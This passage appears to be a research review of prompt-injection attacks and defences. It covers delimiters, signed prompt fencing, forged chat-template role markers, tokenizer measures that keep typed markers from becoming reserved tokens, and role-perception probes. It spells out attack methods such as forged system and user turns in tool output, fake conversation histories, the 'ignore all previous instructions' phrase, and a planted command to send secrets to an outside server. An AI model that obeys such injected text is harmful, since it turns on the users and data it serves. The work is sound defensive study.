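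Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, put this into a formula. Suppose the application picks one of n delimiters at random for each request, and an attacker who knows the whole list guesses one. They assume that a correct guess always succeeds. If p is the average chance that the attack succeeds after a wrong guess, then the overall chance is

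P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × p.

With 100 delimiters and p = 5%, P is 5.95%. With a practically unlimited supply of delimiters, the first term becomes negligible, but P falls only to 5%. Making the boundary harder to guess removes nearly all the risk for a correct parser, because its p is zero, whereas a model's p depends on how it responds to text that is clearly marked as inside the delimiters.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried to lower p by changing how the delimiters looked. Delimiters of ten or more characters worked better than shorter ones, and explicit words such as "BEGIN" helped. Emoji never brought p below 10%. These differences would not affect a parser, which only compares characters.

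The wording around the delimiters mattered even more. The researchers tested five versions of the developer's instructions on GPT-3.5 with the same list of delimiters. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time against the best version, which stated where the user's input was and told the model to ignore instructions in it. They succeeded 95% of the time against the worst, which declared a "valid input zone" and a "code red" for outside commands.

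They tested the best wording and 84 selected delimiters on four models that had to summarise a user's text. They ran 1,200 attack texts five times each on every model. Fewer than 2% of the attempts succeeded against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4% against DeepSeek-V3, and 8.17% against Llama-3.3-70B. They reported no matching run without the defence, so these figures don't show how much of the resistance came from the delimiters.

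A fixed list also has a practical weakness, because a delimiter leaked in one reply may be reused to protect a later request. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) replaced the list with a new random pair of delimiters for every request. On Llama-3.3-70B, an attack that combined altered spelling with urgent language succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the fixed list and 38 of 100 against the new pairs. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 45 and 38, a difference that could be due to chance.

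The same published list, on the same model, had let through only 8.17% of the earlier attacks, so the 88 shows that this average was a poor guide to how the list would perform against a later attack. The fall to 38 is hard to attribute to secrecy, because the attack was a fixed text that the researchers describe as relying on disguise and urgency, not on copying a delimiter. A more likely reason is that the new pairs all had the same conspicuous shape, with rows of equals signs and the word "BEGIN" or "END".

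Fresh delimiters limit the damage from a leak. Under both schemes, the model repeated its delimiters in every run where the attack text contained an instruction to do so, but an attacker can't exploit a leaked delimiter that the application never uses again.

Secrecy can matter more when the model has to match an exact name. Choi and colleagues tested this on simplified web pages where each button had an identifier and the attacker tried to add a fake button with the same identifier as a real one. With numbered identifiers, the attack succeeded in 33% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. With random identifiers, it never succeeded unless the attacker had the right one, and then it succeeded in 60% to 100% of cases. Looking up an identifier is close to what a parser does, which may be why secrecy protects the model here much as it protects a parser.

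The same researchers added random suffixes to the field names in their JSON data and told the models to trust only fields with the right suffix. The attack success rate fell to 3% or less, even when the attacker knew the suffix. Something other than secrecy, perhaps the added instruction, must have caused most of the drop in that case.

### Checking the frame before the model reads it

With the length-and-hash format, a program can verify the frame before it builds the prompt, so the model doesn't have to count bytes or calculate hashes. Developers could then train models to treat framed text as data.

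Verification by a program is useful when text has already passed through several other programs. An application that has just received a name from a form knows that a user wrote it, but a document retrieved from a database months later may have lost any record of its source. A label attached to the text would preserve that record if a program could check that neither had been altered. This check would need a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, instead of the plain hash.

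Peh (2025) built a system of this kind in *Prompt Fencing*. A program wraps each part of a prompt in tags that give its type, its source and whether it is trusted, then signs the text and the labels together. A second program, the gateway, checks every signature and rejects the whole prompt if one is wrong. The check is exact, and creating and verifying the tags takes about two milliseconds per request. In a single test, Peh put a forged "trusted" section into some user text, and the gateway rejected the prompt. But because the gateway rejects the whole prompt, anyone who can type a fake tag could stop the application from processing the rest of it. Escaping tags in user text before signing it would prevent this.

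Peh also tested the tags by having models rate restaurant reviews, some of which contained a false end marker and an instruction to output a particular score. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded without tags, and none of 300 succeeded with them. But the prompts with tags also began with a list of rules, including one never to treat untrusted sections as commands. The prompts without tags had no such warning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tags from that of the warning. It also doesn't show whether the signatures affect the models. The models can't verify the signatures, so Peh assigns verification to the gateway, and acknowledges that current models may still carry out instructions from untrusted sections.

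The remaining option is training, which could make the model's behaviour depend on the frame. *StruQ* (2024) trains a model to follow instructions only in the proper section of a prompt, while a program filters the delimiters out of user data. A model trained this way would have little need for the number 73 or the 64 digits after it. It would only need to recognise a start mark and an end mark, and a program would have to keep both marks out of any outside text.

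## Role markers as reserved tokens, and what happens when they are forged

A reserved token can serve as such a mark because a program can keep it out of outside text by using a tokenizer that never produces the token's number from typed characters. But by default, tokenizers for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually convert a typed marker into the real token.

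A typical tokenizer first searches the string for entries from a table of added tokens, which includes the role markers, and replaces each match with its reserved number. It then splits the remaining text into ordinary subwords. Because the chat template merges all the messages into one string before the tokenizer runs, the search treats a marker from a web page exactly like one the template wrote.

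The tokenizer turns the marker that opens a turn in Alibaba's Qwen3 models into one reserved token if it uses the table, and into six ordinary subwords if it doesn't. Phi-3-mini's marker also became ordinary subwords in Willison's test. Both sequences decode to the same text, so a log of the text can't show which one the model received. The attacker chooses only the characters. The tokenizer runs on the server, so the server's operator decides which token IDs those characters become.

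Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, state the requirement for a safe tokenizer in one line. Let E(t) be the set of token numbers that the tokenizer produces from an outside text t, and let C be the set of reserved tokens that the template uses. Nobody can forge a marker if

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every possible t,

which means that no text produces a reserved token. A default tokenizer fails on the simplest possible t, the marker's own spelling.

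Yang and colleagues checked 256 tokenizers from among the most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, and all of them turned at least one typed marker into a reserved token. In 2024, Willison had suggested that Hugging Face's standard function for applying chat templates should handle the problem, though he wanted confirmation. In the audit, typed markers got through that function with 99.6% of the tokenizers.

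### ChatInject

Forged markers make an injection much more effective. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025; ICLR 2026) compared two versions of the same attack, with identical wording. In the plain version, a tool's output contains a sentence telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, followed by the attacker's instruction. The ChatInject version puts the first sentence between forged system markers and the instruction between forged user markers, all copied from the target model's own template.

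The researchers tested nine models, six of which had public templates: Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama-4-Maverick, GLM-4.5, Kimi-K2 and Grok-2. On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across these six rose from 5.18% to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that gives an agent one poisoned tool result and checks whether the agent then calls the attacker's tool, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

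The results behind these averages vary widely by model. On AgentDojo, the rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 1.0% to 17.2% for Llama-4-Maverick. On InjecAgent, the rate for Grok-2 hardly changed (16.5% to 17.7%). Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has only a light separator between roles, which gives an attacker less to imitate.

Forged markers also let an attacker invent a conversation history. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn conversations in which a user explains why the attacker's action is necessary and an assistant agrees to it. On InjecAgent, these conversations succeeded on average about 8% of the time as plain text and 52.33% of the time with forged markers around each turn. Defences written into the prompt didn't help much. The researchers tested delimiters, warnings and a repeated user request on two models, and forged markers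 still succeeded more often against these defences than a plain injection did against none.

These results don't make clear whether the attack works because of how the markers look or because of the reserved tokens they become. Two further tests in the paper seem to conflict. When the researchers altered 10% of the template's characters, which would stop many markers from matching the tokenizer's table, the attack remained stronger than a plain injection, which suggests that appearance matters. But when they rewrote the template in look-alike Unicode characters, success on Qwen3-235B fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same as for the plain injection. Both tests changed the characters and the tokens together, so neither can separate the two causes.

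### The same characters with different tokens

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated them by keeping the characters fixed. They ran the models on their own machines, which let them supply token numbers instead of strings. For each model, the forged text differed between cases only in the attacker's instruction. It appeared to end the tool message, gave the instruction in a fake system message, and appeared to reopen the user's turn. The researchers prepared each case in four versions.

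| Condition | How the forged markers reach the model | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | As reserved tokens | The attack with a default tokenizer |
| Split | As ordinary subwords | The same characters without the reserved tokens |
| Matched | As reserved tokens, with some ordinary words cut into extra pieces | A control for the length of the sequence |
| Plaintext | Not at all; plain labels such as "System:" replace them | The injection without a template |

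The Matched condition is necessary because splitting the markers also adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a model may behave differently simply because familiar text arrives in an unusual sequence. In Matched, the researchers cut words near the start of the tool's response until the sequence was exactly as long as in Split. The two conditions then have the same characters and the same number of tokens, but only Matched keeps the reserved tokens. The researchers call the difference between them the identity gap:

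Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split),

where ASR is the attack success rate. An attack succeeds if the attacker's tool is among the tool calls in the model's next output.

Each combination of model and attack type had 400 cases, and every case appeared in every condition. If b is the number of cases in which only Matched succeeds and c is the number in which only Split succeeds, then Δ = (b − c)/400. Cases with the same outcome in both conditions do not affect Δ.

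For Llama-3.1-8B on direct harm attacks, where the injected instruction calls a harmful tool, the difference is 97.8 − 39.7 = 58.1 percentage points. The paper reports 58.2 because it subtracts the unrounded rates. In a set of 400 cases, this is about 233 more successful attacks. The rate in the Reserved condition was 98.2%, so the extra tokens by themselves changed the success rate by less than half a point.

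In the other attack type, data stealing, the attacker tries to get the agent to send out the user's data. The table gives the results for both types as percentages and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Attack type | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
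| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |

These rates are averages over three to five runs. Although the models always chose the most likely next token, tiny numerical differences between runs changed the outcome in 0.8% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the configuration. The researchers therefore counted a gap as established only if it was statistically significant in every run, and every gap met that standard except the one for data stealing on Qwen3-8B.

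On three of the four models, the reserved tokens account for most of the attack's success. On Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, the attack worked less well with split markers than with plain labels, so imitating a marker without its reserved token gave the attacker no advantage.

On Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the split markers still had a higher success rate than the plain labels, by 55 points on direct harm and 48 on data stealing, so this model responds mostly to the markers' text. The exact spelling also matters. Capitalizing only the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate on direct harm by 39 points, whereas the same change made a difference of less than 10 points on every other model.

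The gap on Qwen3-8B also depends on what the forged text contains. With two other arrangements of fake messages, it was −0.3 and 18.8 points on direct harm, while the gap on Llama-3.1 stayed close to its original figure, at 55 and 62 points. The larger Qwen3-32B had a gap of 18 points with the original text. The result for Llama-3.1 seems robust, but a single number for Qwen3 isn't very informative.

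### The vector behind the marker

The model uses a token's number only to look up a vector, a long list of values learned in training, and all further computation starts from that vector. Zhan and colleagues tested whether this vector caused the effect. In 510 direct-harm cases, they left the Reserved sequence unchanged and replaced only the vector at each marker's position.

| Vector at the marker's position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
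|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| That of another reserved token | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| That of the most similar ordinary token | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average of the marker's subwords | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| No replacement, marker split into subwords | 78.2% | 39.8% |

The vector of a different reserved token worked about as well as the marker's own, even though that token has another meaning in the template. The models therefore seem to have learned something quite general, such as that a structural token at this position means a new message. On Llama-3.1, the vector of one ordinary token was similar enough to have the full effect, so the effect is not limited to reserved tokens. On Qwen3-8B, both ordinary replacements left the attack about as effective as it was with split markers. The researchers made these changes inside the model, which an attacker who can only send text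 cannot do.

The effect plausibly comes from instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model that continues text into one that answers requests. In this stage, reserved markers appear only at real message boundaries, so their vectors can become a reliable sign that a new instruction is coming. Zhan and colleagues looked for evidence by comparing three models before and after instruction tuning.

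The earlier versions don't end their turns, so the researchers couldn't score complete tool calls. Instead, they supplied the beginning of a tool call and subtracted the model's raw score for the user's tool from its raw score for the attacker's. They then measured how much more this margin favoured the attacker in Matched than in Split. This difference rose from 0.15 to 7.82 on Qwen3-1.7B, from −0.46 to 0.68 on Qwen3-8B, and from −2.60 to 0.33 on Seed-OSS-36B.

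All three pairs moved in the same direction, which supports the explanation, but the sizes of the shifts are harder to interpret. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest final figure here but one of the largest gaps in attack success. The researchers began every tool call in Qwen3's format, which Seed-OSS doesn't use, and this may have distorted its scores.

### Reasoning can help the attacker

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When Zhan and colleagues turned this off, the identity gap on direct harm grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. The attack succeeded slightly more often with reserved tokens, but its success rate with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%. In a run that compared both settings directly, the share of replies to the split version that contained no tool call rose from 25% to 64%.

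So on this model the reserved tokens work without reasoning, whereas the split markers work mostly because the model concludes, by reasoning about the text, that a new turn has begun. Qwen3-32B behaved similarly, though its gap only doubled, from about 18 to 35 points. Reasoning here helped the model interpret a forged boundary as the attacker intended, although developers often hope it will help a model notice an injection.

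### Smaller gaps in complete tasks

The gaps were smaller on AgentDojo, where the agent has to carry the attacker's goal through to the end, than on InjecAgent, which examines a single step. Over 409 pairs of a user task and an injected task, the AgentDojo gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B.

One reason is that the attack succeeds less often to begin with, and the gap can't exceed the success rate in Matched. On a further set of 224 pairs that also included Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS-36B, the attack with reserved tokens succeeded between 2.4% and 41.3% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of task. The relative effect could still be large. In travel tasks on Qwen3-8B, the rate was 30.2% in Matched and 4.7% in Split. The gap was positive in all ten combinations of model and task type, but it was significant in every run for only six.

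### Why an earlier test found no effect

In February 2026, Deng, Wu and colleagues had made nearly the same comparison in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* and found almost no difference. They developed an automated search for forged templates that work on agents whose real templates are secret. To find out why such attacks succeed, they split the role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B. The probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call fell from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on text shaped like tags and not on special tokens.

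Zhan and colleagues repeated this measurement on their own cases. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers lowered the average probability only from 99.998% to 99.860%, which agrees with the earlier result. But when the model wrote its whole response, the same splitting reduced attack success by 54 points.

The model's preference for the attacker's tool weakened considerably, but the probability barely moved because it was so close to 100%. If a model chooses between two tools, a probability p for one of them corresponds to a margin of ln(p/(1 − p)) between their raw scores. By this formula, the drop from 99.998% to 99.860% reduces the margin from about 10.8 to about 6.6. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started lower, it fell from 95.5% to 55.7%.

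Zhan and colleagues also supplied the start of a tool call when they measured the probability, so the model only had to pick a tool. In a full response, it can answer without calling one, which probably explains part of the difference. Deng and colleagues were still partly right about Qwen3-8B, because the text of the markers accounts for most of the attack's effect on that model when the tokenizer splits them normally.

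Yang and colleagues put forged markers into user messages on five models. The real task was to classify a text or answer a question about it, and the injected instruction was to output a certain string. With a system message that only described the task, the instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with a fake turn whose markers were ordinary subwords, and 99.9% when the markers were reserved tokens. Markers that only looked like the real ones therefore added 30.4 percentage points, and reserved tokens added only 7.1 more. But a ceiling limits this result too, since an attack that already succeeds 92.8% of the time can gain at most 7.2 points.

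The reserved tokens mattered much more once the system message included a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data. On Llama-3.1-8B, that sentence reduced the success rate of the plain injection to 4.1%, but a fake turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time with reserved tokens and 50.0% of the time with ordinary subwords. On Ministral-3-8B, the three figures were 0.0%, 99.0% and 23.3%. The sentence had different effects on other models and no effect on gpt-oss-20b. The reserved token seems to help an attacker most when the model would otherwise resist.

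In one test, removing the reserved tokens from a fake system message made the attack more successful. When the real system message only described the task, the fake one succeeded 46.9% of the time with the tokens and 68.0% without them. Without the tokens, the forged text stayed inside the user's message, from which the model was taking its instructions.

### The tokenizer options

The Hugging Face option that split the marker in Willison's test is called `split_special_tokens` and dates from August 2023. An application can use it in three steps:

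1. Encode the text that the template wrote with the option off, so that the real markers become reserved tokens.
2. Encode the outside text with the option on.
3. Join the two lists of numbers.

Turning the option on for the entire prompt would also split the real markers. If the application converted the token numbers back to text before passing the prompt on, the next tokenizer could turn the typed markers into reserved tokens again.

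The `disallowed_special` parameter in tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, lists special tokens, and the library won't encode a text that contains the spelling of any of them. This keeps the tokens out, but like Peh's gateway, it lets anyone who can type a marker into a document stop the application from processing that document. If a developer clears the list, tiktoken encodes the spelling as ordinary subwords, unless the developer has separately allowed the token.

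### Tool markers that the option misses

Both options work only on tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Many models also have added tokens that are not declared special, often including the markers around tool calls and tool responses. The tokenizer still turns each of these into a single number when either option is on.

In *How to understand the special tokens?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user posted a configuration file that sets `split_special_tokens` to false. Its list of additional special tokens includes the turn markers and several image and video markers, but no tool markers. A likely reason for leaving tool markers off such lists is that software often removes special tokens when converting a model's output to text, and an agent program needs the tool markers to find the calls.

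Zhan and colleagues checked how common the problem is among the 400 most downloaded chat models on Hugging Face whose tokenizers load without custom code. These models use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the configurations, used by 255 of the models, an attacker could still produce at least one tool or reasoning marker by typing it, even with the option on. The number of such markers in these 33 ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. Llama-3.1 and gpt-oss had none.

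The audit by Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a somewhat different method. With the option on, 56.6% of the 256 tokenizers they tested still produced a reserved token from typed text. The share was 84.7% for the Qwen family and zero for the models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

To test whether these tokens are useful to an attacker, Zhan and colleagues used them alone to forge a block that imitated the end of one tool response and the start of another. The identity gap was between 9.4 and 19.9 points on the four models that have such tokens. On all four, the attack was 18 to 51 points weaker than the fake system message. Even so, the option leaves a weakness in the channel through which agents receive most outside text.

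### Encoding trusted and untrusted text separately

A more complete defence removes the table of added tokens when the tokenizer reads outside text. Zhan and colleagues call their version a source-aware encoder. The application has to record which parts of the prompt are untrusted. The program encodes those parts with a copy of the tokenizer that has no table, encodes everything else normally, and joins the token numbers in their original order.

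This works for most models because the subword step can only produce numbers from the base vocabulary, and the reserved tokens usually have numbers above that range. Without the table, no text is converted into reserved tokens.

Kimi-K2 is an exception, because five of its tool markers have token IDs inside the base vocabulary. For such models, the program splits the text into the fewest vocabulary entries possible without using a reserved token. Such a split always exists, because the vocabulary includes every individual byte.

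A developer might try to get the same result by calling the subword step directly. Zhan and colleagues found that this fails without an error message. The direct call skips the preparation before that step, so it loses leading spaces and some accents and returns nothing for emoji. Developers can easily miss the fault because the markers they would test with contain only plain characters.

Yang and colleagues use the same principle in nameless tokenization. Their program fills the template with placeholders, finds the markers the template added, and turns those directly into numbers. All other text goes through a tokenizer that lacks the table. The program only needs to examine the template's output, so the same code works for different models. On prompts without an attack, it produced the same tokens as the standard tokenizer.

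Both methods keep the outside text intact, unlike deleting markers or using the filter in StruQ. That filter gives the same result for a marker and an empty string, so later programs can't tell which was there. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count, identify or remove the markers in a passage. Accuracy was 2.2% when a filter deleted the markers and 59.9% with nameless tokenization. It was only 8.5% with the standard tokenizer, partly because a model that tries to copy an end marker ends its own reply. This matters to people who ask a model about chat templates, but probably to few others.

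Zhan and colleagues' encoder appears to do almost no harm to ordinary traffic. They ran it on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo and 17 from InjecAgent, all free of injections, with the tokenizers of three models, and no tokens changed. They also had an agent carry out 57 AgentDojo tasks without an attack, and it completed 69.0% with the encoder and 64.9% without it. That difference was not significant, and the test was too small to reliably detect a change of less than about 13.6 percentage points. The unchanged tokens are stronger evidence, because a model should not perform worse on the same input.

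### Attackers who look for substitutes

The encoder ensures that no outside text becomes a reserved token, but the model may still respond to text that resembles a marker or has a similar effect on the model. Zhan and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows about the defence and tries other spellings of the markers, none of which produces a reserved token. For each model, they selected the best spelling on one set of direct-harm cases and measured its success on another. For comparison, they also tried six simple respellings fixed in advance.

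| Model | No defence | Encoder, fixed respellings | Encoder, searched substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7% | 74.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0% | 52.8% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0% | 26.3% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 33.0% | 72.6% |

The encoder looks like a strong defence against the fixed respellings on three of the models, but it removes only 1.6 to 12.2 points against the search. The search wasn't especially large, with 115 to 133 candidates per model.

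The encoder is still worth using, since it adds almost no overhead and stops anyone who simply copies a model's published markers. But the drop from 98% to 40% on Llama-3.1 is for an attacker who doesn't react to the defence, so a developer shouldn't count on the same protection.

### Hosted models and current software

Zhan and colleagues studied only open-weight models that they ran themselves. Customers of a hosted model usually send text and can't see how the provider tokenizes it, so they can't make the same comparison. A provider may reject typed markers, split them or let them through.

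Forged markers can still work on hosted models. Chang and colleagues tested templates from open models on three closed models. With markers from a related open model, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1% for GPT-4o and from 8.2% to 37.0% for Grok-3, but only from 8.2% to 10.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the markers were converted to reserved tokens or worked as ordinary text because they looked like role markers.

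The defaults remain unsafe for people who run their own models. The September 2026 audit by Yang and colleagues found that every tokenizer it covered could still produce reserved tokens from typed text unless a developer changed the settings. Zhan and colleagues also tested vLLM, a common program for serving open-weight models. In version 0.11.0, all six markers they typed into user messages and tool results reached the model as reserved tokens.

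vLLM also had a security flaw with a related cause. Models that accept images use placeholder tokens to mark where an image belongs. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, someone could type the spelling of such a placeholder into a prompt without attaching an image. vLLM then looked for image data that didn't exist, and the process could crash. Here the forged token misled an ordinary program, before the model had any chance to interpret it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), an advisory first published on 5 May, rates the severity as high.

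The flaw affected versions from 0.6.1 until the developers fixed it in 0.20.0. The description of the fix mentions image and video placeholders but not role markers, and there seems to be no published test of how current versions treat a role marker in a tool result. An operator can check by passing such a result through the server's own tokenizer and looking for reserved token numbers where the outside text should be.

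## When the boundary is correct and the model still misreads the role

A program that encodes outside text separately can guarantee that every reserved token in a prompt came from the template. The tool markers then show exactly where the tool's output begins and ends, and any program can find a token's role by looking for the last marker before it. A language model instead computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer, and anything it has worked out about who wrote the token has to be somewhere in those numbers.

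Role perception is the model's internal estimate of which role a token belongs to. This estimate, encoded in the model's activations, can differ from the role that the markers in the sequence assign. For example, if an instruction on a web page sits between correct tool markers but the model represents it as the user's, the model may follow it.

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal whether a model has misread the role. A model that ignores an injected instruction may have perceived it as tool output, in which case it should also ignore the same instruction in other words. It may instead have recognised the wording from attacks in its training data, in which case a reworded attack could still succeed. A test that uses familiar attacks gives the same result in both cases.

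### Role probes

To measure role perception directly, Ye and colleagues trained role probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts some property of the text, while the model itself stays unchanged. For a token t with activations h_t, the probability that a role probe assigns to role r is

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s),

where the sum runs over all the roles s, and training sets one list of weights w and one constant b for each role. The probe is linear because it only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The user score of a token (the paper's term is "Userness") is the probability the probe gives to the user role, and the other roles have scores of the same kind. The researchers mostly read the activations at a middle layer.

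They trained the probes on neutral text, meaning web text that wasn't written as part of a chat. For each model they took 250 passages and put every passage between the markers of each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning.

The researchers trained the probe on passages that each appeared in all five roles, so it couldn't identify a role from the wording and had to learn what the markers do to the activations. In real conversations, the wording differs by role. Text between user markers is mostly questions and requests, and reasoning reads like notes. A probe trained on conversations could do well by recognising questions, and its score then wouldn't measure the effect of the markers. The researchers also left out the marker tokens themselves and added random filler so that a passage's position didn't reveal its role. They accepted a probe only if it could identify the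 roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

### One conversation with three sets of markers

The researchers then measured the reasoning score of each token in a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned and answered twice. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the answers.

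Next they removed all the markers. The former reasoning still scored 83%, even though the probe had learned only from the effect of markers and its scores should have become uninformative without them. Finally, they put the whole conversation between user markers. The former reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the text seems to push the activations in the same direction as the reasoning markers do, and more strongly than the user markers push them away.

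That was one conversation on one model. In a larger check, the researchers took 200 conversations with real users' messages, had each of four models write its own replies, and put both the messages and the replies between tool markers. This resembles an injection, where text that sounds like a user arrives as a tool's output. The table shows the average scores for the users' text.

| Model | User score between user markers | User score between tool markers | Tool score between tool markers |
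|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool markers lowered the user score by 3 to 12 points, a much smaller effect than the wording had. However, one pair of markers enclosed each whole conversation, so much of the text was far from the opening marker. An instruction directly after a marker might give a different result.

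Style also affected what models did. A separate attack, which imitated a model's own reasoning, succeeded far less often when the researchers put the same argument in ordinary prose. In a later write-up of the work, *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) report that most closed frontier models can now resist this attack. They suspect that these models have learned to distrust text that resembles reasoning but still don't perceive roles correctly.

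### Claiming a role in plain words

An outsider can also state who is speaking. To test this, Ye and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a shell, a folder containing a file of secrets, and the task of summarising a web page. They used 212 versions of the page, which all contained the same command to send the secrets to an outside server and differed only in the text around it. Of these, 73 named a source in plain words, 42 used the message headers of other models, 67 used small variations on such formats, and 30 claimed no role.

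The researchers measured the user score of only the command, not the claim or the rest of the page. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by user score. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest.

This could mean only that claiming to be the user works, with the score rising as a side effect. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that takes the claimed role into account. If p is the chance that the attack succeeds and U is the user score between 0 and 1, their estimates give

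ln(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01 U + 0.84 (if the text claims to be the user's) − 0.64 (if it claims to be a tool's).

The formula predicts success rates of about 47% and 75% for two versions that both claim to come from the user but score 0.2 and 0.4. Raising the score by 0.14 has as much effect as claiming to come from the user. So the score adds information beyond the claimed role, at least for this command, on this model, in ten Wikipedia articles.

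### What a linear probe cannot prove about cause

A probe can show that a linear classifier can read some information from the activations, but not that the model uses that information. The experiments with rewritten text do show that style affects success, because the researchers changed the style and success fell. But the change may have lowered the probe's score while reducing success by some other route, such as making the argument less familiar to the model. To show that the effect passes through perceived role, someone would have to change the activations along the probe's direction, without changing the text, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

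A low score for the true role doesn't prove that the model has stopped representing the markers either. The probe learned how markers affect neutral text. When markers and style disagree, the model might still represent the markers in a part of its activations that this probe doesn't measure. A probe trained on text whose style and markers conflict could test that. Ye and colleagues' claim that the boundary "does not exist in latent space" (the space of possible activations) goes further than their measurements. The method also needs roles that a linear classifier can separate. Ye and colleagues report that user and assistant text separate well in every model they tested, that reasoning does so less often, and that separation is unusually good for all roles in gpt-oss-20b.

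The link between perceived role and success extends to newer models. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and measured how much injected text resembled system text. They used 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless prompts in the same layout. AUROC is the chance that a random injection scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.822 for injections that succeeded and 0.631 for those that failed. On Gemma, it was 0.802 and 0.757, a much smaller difference.

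A measure of how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's task predicted success better, reaching 0.949 and 0.887 for successful injections. Role perception is therefore probably only part of what decides whether an injection works. Gupta and Tembey also describe a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 agent turns on Qwen3-8B, each with an injection that a probe had detected. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly identified the risk but did nothing to defend against it. Correct role perception might therefore not be enough, because a model can evidently detect that something is wrong with a text and act on it anyway.

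### Shortcuts in place of roles

If models don't read roles mainly from the markers, training might teach them to. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples designed to make it rank system messages above user messages. The model then refused a forbidden request 99.8% of the time when the user's message contained a sentence lifting the restriction. But it refused almost as often, 99.2% of the time, when the same sentence was in the system message, which did have the authority to lift the restriction. Before training, it had refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. The model had apparently learned to react to the sentence regardless of which message contained it.

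The researchers next trained models on harmless examples and used attacks only for testing, to keep the models from memorising attacks. In each example, the system message set a task and the user message was text that could also pass for a request. In one, the task was to decide whether a question called for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The right output was "Hypothetical", because the model was meant to treat user text only as data. After training on about 2,300 such examples, Llama-3-8B resisted most attacks from two of the four test sets.

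One of the model's failures suggested that it had learned a shortcut. It obeyed a user's request to check grammar, a task resembling the system messages in its training data. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples, the outputs hardly changed, because the model was identifying the instruction by the type of task. After they added swapped examples to the training data, resistance to attempts to extract the system message rose from 33% to 96% on one test set.

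The improved model had another shortcut. If the system message began with a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", and only then gave the task, the model often followed the user's text instead. On a simple password-checking test, adding one such sentence before the task reduced correct answers from 100% to below 50%. Putting the same sentences after the task did much less harm.

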